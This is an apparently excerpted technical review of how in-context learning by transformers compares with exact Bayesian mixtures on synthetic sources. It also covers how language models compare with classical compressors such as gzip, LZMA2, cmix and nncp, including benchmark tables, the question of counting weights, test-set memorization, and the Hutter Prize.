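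Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper limit on the mixture's loss. A program of L instructions has a prior probability of 7^−L, so the mixture's loss on that program's output is at most L·log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.8·L. They tightened the limit by deleting instructions that had no effect, which often shortened a program by a third. If 20 instructions remain, the limit is about 56 bits.

All the networks had a lower average loss than this limit. The researchers consider this a real achievement, because the limit is calculated from the program that generated the data, and the networks never saw that program. But they also call the limit loose. Many programs print the same output, and each one adds to the probability the mixture gives that output. If 1,000 equally short programs print it, the mixture's true loss is about 10 bits lower than the limit. A network could therefore beat the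 limit and still predict much worse than the best predictor.

An exact reference can be computed if the programs are short enough to list. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a machine with five instruction types. To predict a hidden program's next output from a few input-output examples, they kept the programs that fit the examples and, for each possible output, added up the weights of the programs that produce it. In a smaller version with programs of up to six instructions, the exact mixture's expected loss fell from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits after eight.

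They used this reference to test existing language models in 105 configurations. The most accurate configuration answered 92% of questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, the predictions were further from the exact mixture than those of a predictor that gives equal probability to 0, 1 and the end of the output.

This comparison doesn't measure the gap defined above. The models had never trained on this prior, and the prompts didn't describe the machine or how it weights programs, so a model with sensible expectations about ordinary programs could score badly. The researchers also selected the test tasks for length and difficulty, so the mixture is not the best predictor for that set.

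### Markov chains

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) explains that for a Markov chain whose contexts have independent probabilities, the exact mixture can be a separate counting rule for each context. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found that transformers learn to predict such chains in stages. The loss drops quickly, plateaus, and drops again when the network starts to use the previous symbol. A large gap between the network and the best predictor may therefore mean only that training stopped too early.

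If the length of the relevant context varies, the network also has to infer which context to use. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) compared transformers with context-tree weighting on sequences of 1,536 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, with contexts of up to five symbols. Transformers with one layer did little better than a predictor that ignores context. Those with two or more layers stayed close to the exact mixture computed by context-tree weighting throughout the sequence, and the improvement from extra layers leveled off at about four.

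Zhou and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some of the network's attention heads, which copy information between positions, collect the last few symbols. Others find earlier positions with the same context. The network must then weight each context length. For contexts of up to D symbols, they designed a transformer that does this exactly with D + 2 layers, which is seven here. Trained networks with only two layers do nearly as well by approximating the weights.

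*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that networks trained on a mix of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains learn to choose the right order for each sequence. It compares the networks with counting rules for each order, which shows which rule a network resembles but not how far it falls short of the best predictor. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer with exact mixtures over two or three kinds of regression problem. The transformer followed the mixture closely, but the paper measures squared error instead of bits.

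The most detailed measurements in bits come from Feder and Urbanke. In their hardest case, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and the other with eight. The two values follow separate Markov chains, and the table that assigns symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. The exact mixture adds up 259,459,200 possible tables. These are the redundancies per symbol after 1,024 symbols, with two training runs for each network:

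| Predictor | Redundancy in bits |
|---|---|
| Exact mixture | 0.0378 |
| Transformer with eight layers | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
| Mixture that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Transformer with two layers | 0.143 and 0.134 |

The exact mixture's figure is close to the estimate from counting parameters. The two chains together have 58 free probabilities, which gives an estimate of 0.72 × 58/1,024 ≈ 0.041 bits. An ordinary Markov chain on 16 symbols has 240 free probabilities.

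Training on more data helps identify the cause of a gap. Quadrupling the number of training sequences reduced the two-layer network's gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, so the network was probably too small. Doubling the training data for the eight-layer network cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, which suggests it was still learning.

### Sources outside the training prior

Test sources usually come from the same prior as the training sources, so a small gap doesn't show what the network does on other data. Feder and Urbanke changed the sources after training, while the mixture kept the original prior.

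In one test, the networks had learned a fixed table that assigned 64 symbols to pairs, and the researchers then shuffled the symbols. The mixture still treats them as the original pairs, so part of its redundancy, or extra loss, never disappears, even on long sequences. After 1,024 symbols, its redundancy was 2.299 bits per symbol and the transformer's was 2.309, so the two were close but both predicted very poorly. A mixture over ordinary Markov chains on 64 symbols would eventually learn the new pattern.

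In another test, both hidden chains changed after 256 symbols. The mixture assumes that sources never change, so it keeps using the old data. The transformer did much the same, and 768 symbols after the change its loss was still 0.350 bits per symbol higher than it would have been without the change. The increase predicted from the mixture was 0.345.

The mixture can predict both a network's mistakes and its successes. A benchmark that reports only the gap would hide these mistakes, so it should also report the redundancy relative to the informed predictor.

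### How the comparison can mislead

A weak reference can make a poor network look nearly perfect. In the table above, one of the two-layer transformers is within 0.01 bits of the mixture that ignores the pairs. Anyone who mistook that mixture for the best possible predictor would conclude that the network had almost nothing left to learn, although its true gap is 0.096 bits. They could discover the mistake only with a better predictor, either a larger network that beats the supposed optimum or a mixture that uses more of the structure. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a standard method for modeling text, did much worse than context-tree weighting in tests by Zhou and colleagues, so beating it would have been little evidence that a network was close to optimal.

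Averages can hide failures on rare sources. In the prior that Grau-Moya and colleagues used for tree models, half of all trees have no branches, so half of the test sequences are flips of a biased coin. Contexts of 11 or more symbols were too rare for reliable results. The random programs are even more uneven. Only about one in 5,000 printed anything irregular, so a test set of 6,000 would contain about one such output. Guessing at random on every irregular output would add only about 0.2 bits to a network's average loss per sequence. The researchers later raised the share of irregular outputs from 0.02% to 2.5% by sampling programs differently, but they had not yet retrained their networks on the new data.

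A network can nearly match the mixture's average loss and still predict some sources badly. Suppose a network matches the mixture except after one particular opening, which occurs in one sequence out of 1,000. After that opening, it predicts 50–50 for the next 100 symbols. This adds at most 0.1 bits to the average total loss. But if a deterministic source always starts this way, the network loses 100 bits on those symbols, while the mixture may lose almost nothing. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that, for a source with prior weight w, a gap of η bits in average total loss allows an extra loss of η/w bits on that source, up to a constant factor.

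We can find such failures by reporting results separately for each kind of source and including more of the rare sources in the test. We should also report results separately for each position. The eight-layer transformer's gap in the table was about 0.002 bits after 1,024 symbols but 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256, when the data still left some doubt about which symbols belonged together.

A network may memorize the sources in its training set if there are a limited number of them. Zhou and colleagues trained on 20,000 trees. On any of those trees, the loss of a mixture over all 20,000 would exceed the informed predictor's by at most log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits. For a predictor that has to learn the probabilities of a tree with 21 equally common contexts from a single sequence, the excess is about 100 bits. A network that had memorized the training trees could therefore have a much lower loss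 on them than context-tree weighting. No predictor can do that on average on new trees from the prior, so Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on new trees.

A network that has memorized its training sources therefore has a negative gap on them and a large positive gap on new ones. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found that the network and the training set must both exceed a certain size before a transformer learns to estimate a new chain's probabilities instead of memorizing the training patterns. Feder and Urbanke drew a new source for every training sequence, so memorizing sources does not help.

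### What a small gap shows

On new sources from the training prior, a small gap means the network's probabilities are usually close to the mixture's. By Pinsker's inequality, if the gap is 0.0024 bits, the two predictors' probabilities for any event differ by at most 2.9 percentage points on average.

The evidence covers only one mixture, one prior and the sequence lengths in the test. It also doesn't show how the network computes its predictions. Feder and Urbanke point out that a network can match the mixture's loss without calculating the mixture's weights on the possible sources.

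A language model's gap on synthetic chains also doesn't carry over to English, because no one can specify the family of sources or the prior for ordinary text.

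## Comparing language models with classical compressors on real data

Without a prior for ordinary text, there is no exact best predictor to compare a network with, so researchers compare language models with compression programs such as gzip. A model's log loss on a file is also the file's compressed size, so the two can be compared directly. The result depends heavily on whether that size includes the model's weights, which can take up far more space than the file.

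### How to make the comparison fair

1. Give every program the same bytes, in a format that suits it.
2. Cut the data into blocks of the same length for every program, or let each program use as much of the past as it can. Preferably report both.
3. Measure bits per byte of the original file. Models split text into tokens of different lengths, so losses per token are not comparable. A loss of 4 bits per token is 1 bit per byte if the average token has four bytes, but 0.8 if it has five.
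4. State whether the compressed size includes the weights, and why.
5. Report time and memory for both compression and decompression.
6. Decompress the result and check that it matches the original.

An encoder's actual output can be longer than the calculated log loss. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes one reason, found in a compressor built on a small language model. Many encoders divide the total probability into 65,536 equal shares, and every token needs at least one. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, these minimum shares use up 75% of the total, which adds about 2 bits per token when the model is confident. Using 16.8 million shares reduces this to about 0.004 bits per token.

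Researchers disagree about whether to count a model's weights as part of the compressed size, as *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) notes. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) counts them because a receiver can't decode the file without them. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) leaves them out because one set of weights can serve a very large volume of data. Leaving them out is reasonable for ranking models by how well they predict, but a model that contained the whole test file would then compress it to almost nothing.

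### Chinchilla against gzip, LZMA2, PNG and FLAC

The best-known comparison is by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, on a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006. Chinchilla could handle only a short context, so the researchers cut all the data into blocks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each one separately. They also ran the classical programs on whole files.

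The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. LZMA2 is the compression method 7-Zip uses, PNG is an image format, and FLAC is an audio format.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| gzip, short blocks | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| LZMA2, short blocks | 50.0 | 62.4 | 38.2 |
| PNG, whole file | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
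| FLAC, whole file | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla, short blocks, without weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, short blocks, with weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

When its weights were not counted, Chinchilla beat every classical program in the comparison, even on images and speech, although its training data were mainly text. The paper's abstract gives lower figures than its table, at 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech. With the weights included, the compressed files were 140 times as large as the originals.

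The short blocks put programs that start with no knowledge of the data at a serious disadvantage, more than doubling the size of LZMA2's output on text. Chinchilla's output is a sixth the size of LZMA2's when both compress blocks of the same size, but more than a third the size when LZMA2 can use the whole file.

The data format also put the specialized programs at a disadvantage. The researchers reduced each sound sample from 16 bits to 8 and cut the images into small grayscale patches. On this data, LZMA2 slightly outperformed FLAC on speech and PNG on images. When Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues later used 16-bit speech from the same collection, FLAC compressed it to 53.8% of its original size and LZMA2 only to 69.9%. Chinchilla's better result than FLAC's is therefore weak evidence that it would compress ordinary audio files better.

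The tokenizer also affects compression. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers of their own in several sizes, using either single characters or a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. The larger vocabulary made the smallest model's compressed output 16% smaller but the largest model's 41% larger.

### How much text repays the weights

A model's weights are worth sending if they save more space than they take up. The break-even amount of data is

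size of weights ÷ (rival's compression rate − model's compression rate).

At 2 bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB. On text it saves 23.0% − 8.3% = 14.7% of the original size compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress 140/0.147 ≈ 950 GB of text to save as much space as its weights occupy. Compared with gzip, it would have to compress about 580 GB. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, reduced the text to 8.9% of its original size and would need about 100 GB to offset its weights when compared with LZMA2. These estimates assume that the compression rates stay the same on much larger collections of text.

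There is therefore a best model size for any amount of data. Delétang and colleagues found that adding weights to small transformers first reduced the total size of the compressed data and the weights, then increased it. One of their models, with 3.2 million weights, compressed enwik9 to 17.7% of its original size with the weights included, which is better than LZMA2. The model had trained on the first tenth of that file, but this is legitimate when the weights are counted, because the receiver needs only the compressed data, the weights and a short program.

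### Small transformers with their weights counted

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for models small enough to beat classical compressors under this rule. They trained transformers on 165 GB of text, images, speech or mixtures of these, then used them to compress 1 GB of each type of data from collections not used in training. For example, they trained the text model on Wikipedia, books, patents and scientific papers and tested it on Reddit posts. The weights took up at most 40 MB, or 4% of the size of the test data.

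They also tested nncp, a program by Fabrice Bellard. It uses a prequential code, in which a transformer starts with random weights and learns from the file while compressing it, so the weights never have to be sent. These are the results, again as a percentage of the original size:

| Data | Trained transformer, with weights | nncp | LZMA2 | Best specialized program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 21.7 | 20.4 | 28.6 | none tested |
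| Images | 28.5 | 28.1 | 54.5 | 26.0 (JPEG-XL) |
| Speech | 48.7 | 50.9 | 69.9 | 53.8 (FLAC) |

The trained transformers easily beat LZMA2 and, on speech, every other program. They lost to JPEG-XL on images, although the paper's abstract lists it among the programs they beat. They also lost to nncp on text and, narrowly, on images, despite having seen 165 times as much data in training. One likely reason is that nncp can use more weights because it doesn't have to send them. Its largest published version has 187 million weights, while the transformers have about 20 million.

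Transformers trained on one kind of data failed to beat the standard compressors on another kind. A model trained on a mixture of all three kinds compressed each almost as well as models trained on that kind alone.

The neural compressors were also much slower. The trained transformer took more than five days to compress a gigabyte of text and nncp took 28 hours, while LZMA2 took 15 minutes and gzip took less than two. Decompression with the trained transformers takes even longer, because they must recover each byte before they can predict the next.

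### Larger models on text, images, sound and video

*Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models, with a separate model for each kind of data, and did not count the weights in the compressed size. Its method, LMCompress, uses Llama 3 with 8 billion weights for text and the image model iGPT for pictures and video frames. The published version, *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025), reports that LMCompress reduced medical abstracts to 9.1% of their original size, compared with 25.1% for zpaq, the best classical program in that test.

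However, zpaq's compressed output fell to 18.9% of the original size when the data was compressed as a single file, and rose to 47.8% with blocks of 8,192 bytes. Compared with the single-file result, LMCompress's advantage is closer to a factor of two than three. Llama 3's weights take up 16 GB, so LMCompress would have to compress about 160 GB of such text before the space it saved over single-file zpaq equaled the size of the weights.

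For text, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the first 64 MB of each collection and tested it on later parts. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on the medical abstracts, but on legal texts it reduced the compressed output from 5.9% to 4.9% of the original size. A fairer comparison would let the classical programs process the same 64 MB first.

LMCompress reduced one set of photographs to 14.6% of its original size, compared with 31.2% for JPEG-XL, but it took almost 13 hours and JPEG-XL took 96 seconds. Its speech model is more practical. With 300 million weights, it reduced one set of recordings to 18.3% in under five minutes, while the best classical program, OptimFROG, took nine minutes and reached 25.4%. At 2 bytes per weight, the model occupies 600 MB, and the space it saves over OptimFROG would exceed that after about 8 GB of speech. *Large Language Models for Lossless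 Image Compression* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a language model compressed images better than the best classical and learned methods.

Later work has concentrated on smaller models and speed. Nacrith combines a language model of 135 million weights with simple statistics that adapt to the file. It compressed enwik8, the first 100 MB of enwik9, to 11.7 MB, while the best classical result in the benchmark below is 14.6 MB. But Nacrith's weights take up about 500 MB, so the total is five times the size of the original file. Nacrith would have to compress about 17 GB of similar text before its total, including the weights, matched that of the best classical compressor.

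*Diffuse to Compress* (2026) cites a study by Nardone and Ferragina of 30 language models on source code, which is even easier to compress than ordinary text. Small models were relatively fast, but all were limited by having to predict one token at a time. The leading commercial models are harder to test because an exact comparison needs the model's probability for every token in the file, which companies rarely provide.

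### Compression contests

Two public contests use enwik9 and count the combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor. Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by this total and sets no limit on time or memory. These results are from its March 2026 update. The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Program | Method | Total size, MB | Time to compress | Memory |
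|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp 3.2 | Transformer | 107.3 | 67 hours | 7.6 GB |
| cmix 21 | Context mixing | 108.2 | 173 hours | 31 GB |
| fx2-cmix | Context mixing | 110.4 | 76 hours | 8.8 GB |
| xz | Lempel–Ziv | 197.4 | 1.6 hours | 6 GB |
| CTW | Context-tree weighting | 212.0 | 5.3 hours | 144 MB |
| gzip | Lempel–Ziv | 322.6 | 101 seconds | 1.6 MB |

Context mixing combines the predictions of many small models, each based on a different part of the preceding data, and adjusts their weights after every bit. According to Tacconelli, cmix uses more than 2,000 such models and a recurrent neural network.

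The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter funds, rewards improvements in compressing the same file under tighter limits. Its rules forbid graphics processors and outside data, and allow at most 10 GB of memory. The time limit depends on the computer's speed and is about 50 hours on one of the official test machines. These limits exclude nncp, which runs on a graphics processor, and cmix, which needs too much memory.

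The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists fx2-cmix, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, as the latest winner, with a total of 110.8 MB in September 2024. The total is slightly larger than in Mahoney's ranking because it also includes the compressor. The next winner needs a total below 109.7 MB.

The rules allow entrants to tune their programs to this one file. For example, *fx2-cmix* adds a transformation for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are heavily overfitted to enwik9. A 2026 submission, *cmix-obias*, includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights. Because the program's size counts toward the total, such additions help only if they save more bytes than they take up. But a choice that takes only a few bytes to describe, such as a learning rate, can still come from many trial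 runs on the test file.

### Learning from the file or arriving trained

A network like nncp learns only from the file. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes the same method for language models, in which the sender transmits the training program instead of the weights. The resulting code length can be compared directly with that of context-tree weighting on the same file, because both predictors start without data and everything they learn adds to the code length.

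Chinchilla was trained on a vast amount of text before the test, and its 8.3% compression rate doesn't count the bits needed to describe what it learned. A universal code is guaranteed to use at most as many bits as any predictor in its class, plus the bits needed to identify that predictor. For a mixture over programs, identifying Chinchilla could take up to 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, while the test file has 8 billion. Chinchilla can therefore beat any universal code on this file by a wide margin without contradicting the code's guarantee.

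We could make the comparison fair by counting the network's weights in its compressed size, or by letting the universal code process the network's training text before the test. At the speed in the table, context-tree weighting would need about 37 days to process 165 GB, and far more memory than it used in the benchmark.

Learning from the file alone is a great disadvantage when the file is short. On a 152 KB copy of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Tacconelli reports 0.92 bits per byte for Nacrith, 1.63 for cmix and 3.96 for nncp, which does worse than gzip because the file ends before its network has learned much. These results show the value of prior knowledge of English, and perhaps of this particular book.

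### Test text that the model has already seen

If a model has memorized part of the test file, its compression rate on that file is too low. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may well have contained articles from enwik9. If the model compressed unseen articles to 9.2% of their size and could encode a memorized tenth of the file in almost no bits, its average would be the reported 8.3%. Counting the weights as part of the compressed size removes this problem, because the total then includes the memorized text stored in them.

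When the compressed size excludes the model's weights, the safest test is text written after the model's training data ended. Nacrith compressed one such document to 0.72 bits per byte, so it doesn't need memorized text to compress well. But the document may be easier to predict than *Alice*, so the result doesn't show whether the model had memorized that book.

Compressing both old and new texts with a program that learns only from the file, such as cmix, helps to separate the two explanations. If the model's output is half the size of cmix's on old texts but 70% of the size on similar new ones, memorization is a likely cause of the difference. The same check works for images. If iGPT had memorized pictures from ImageNet, a common source of training images, it should have a larger advantage over JPEG-XL there than on other photographs. In the LMCompress results, iGPT's output was 45% of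 the size of JPEG-XL's on ImageNet pictures and 47% on the other set, so there is little sign of memorization.

Random details in a text provide more direct evidence of whether a model was trained on it. A ten-digit serial number chosen at random takes at least 33 bits on average to encode with any predictor that hasn't seen it. If a model encodes many such numbers in 5 bits each on their first appearance in the file, they must have been in its training data.

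Freshly generated data avoid the problem. The *Generic Compression Benchmark* uses the output of random programs run under a time limit, so each tester can generate a new file.

### What beating a classical compressor shows

If a network compresses a file to a smaller size than gzip does, not counting the network's weights, then it predicts the file better than gzip. This is a low standard, since gzip can look back only 32 KB. The theorem that Lempel–Ziv compression approaches the best possible rate doesn't apply to gzip, because it requires memory that grows with the file. The guarantees for Lempel–Ziv cover stationary sources and finite-state compressors, in the limit, and those for context-tree weighting cover tree models. Both leave out many patterns that an efficient program could find in a text.

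These programs therefore set a minimum standard for a good predictor. On enwik9, nncp's output is about half the size of the context-tree program's, although both learn only from the file. A network could produce output 30% smaller than the context-tree program's and still be far behind nncp.

Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy of the source. Language models have not gone below this limit, although Li and colleagues write that large models are "shattering the Shannon entropy upper bound". The entropies that Tacconelli's program beats come from simple models of the file, which predict each byte from at most the two before it. Beating them shows that text has longer patterns than these models can use.

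As with Solomonoff's predictor, a compressed file gives only an upper limit on the loss of the best efficient predictor. The best total for enwik9 under the Hutter Prize's rules fell by 5% between 2019 and 2024, and no one knows how much further it can fall.
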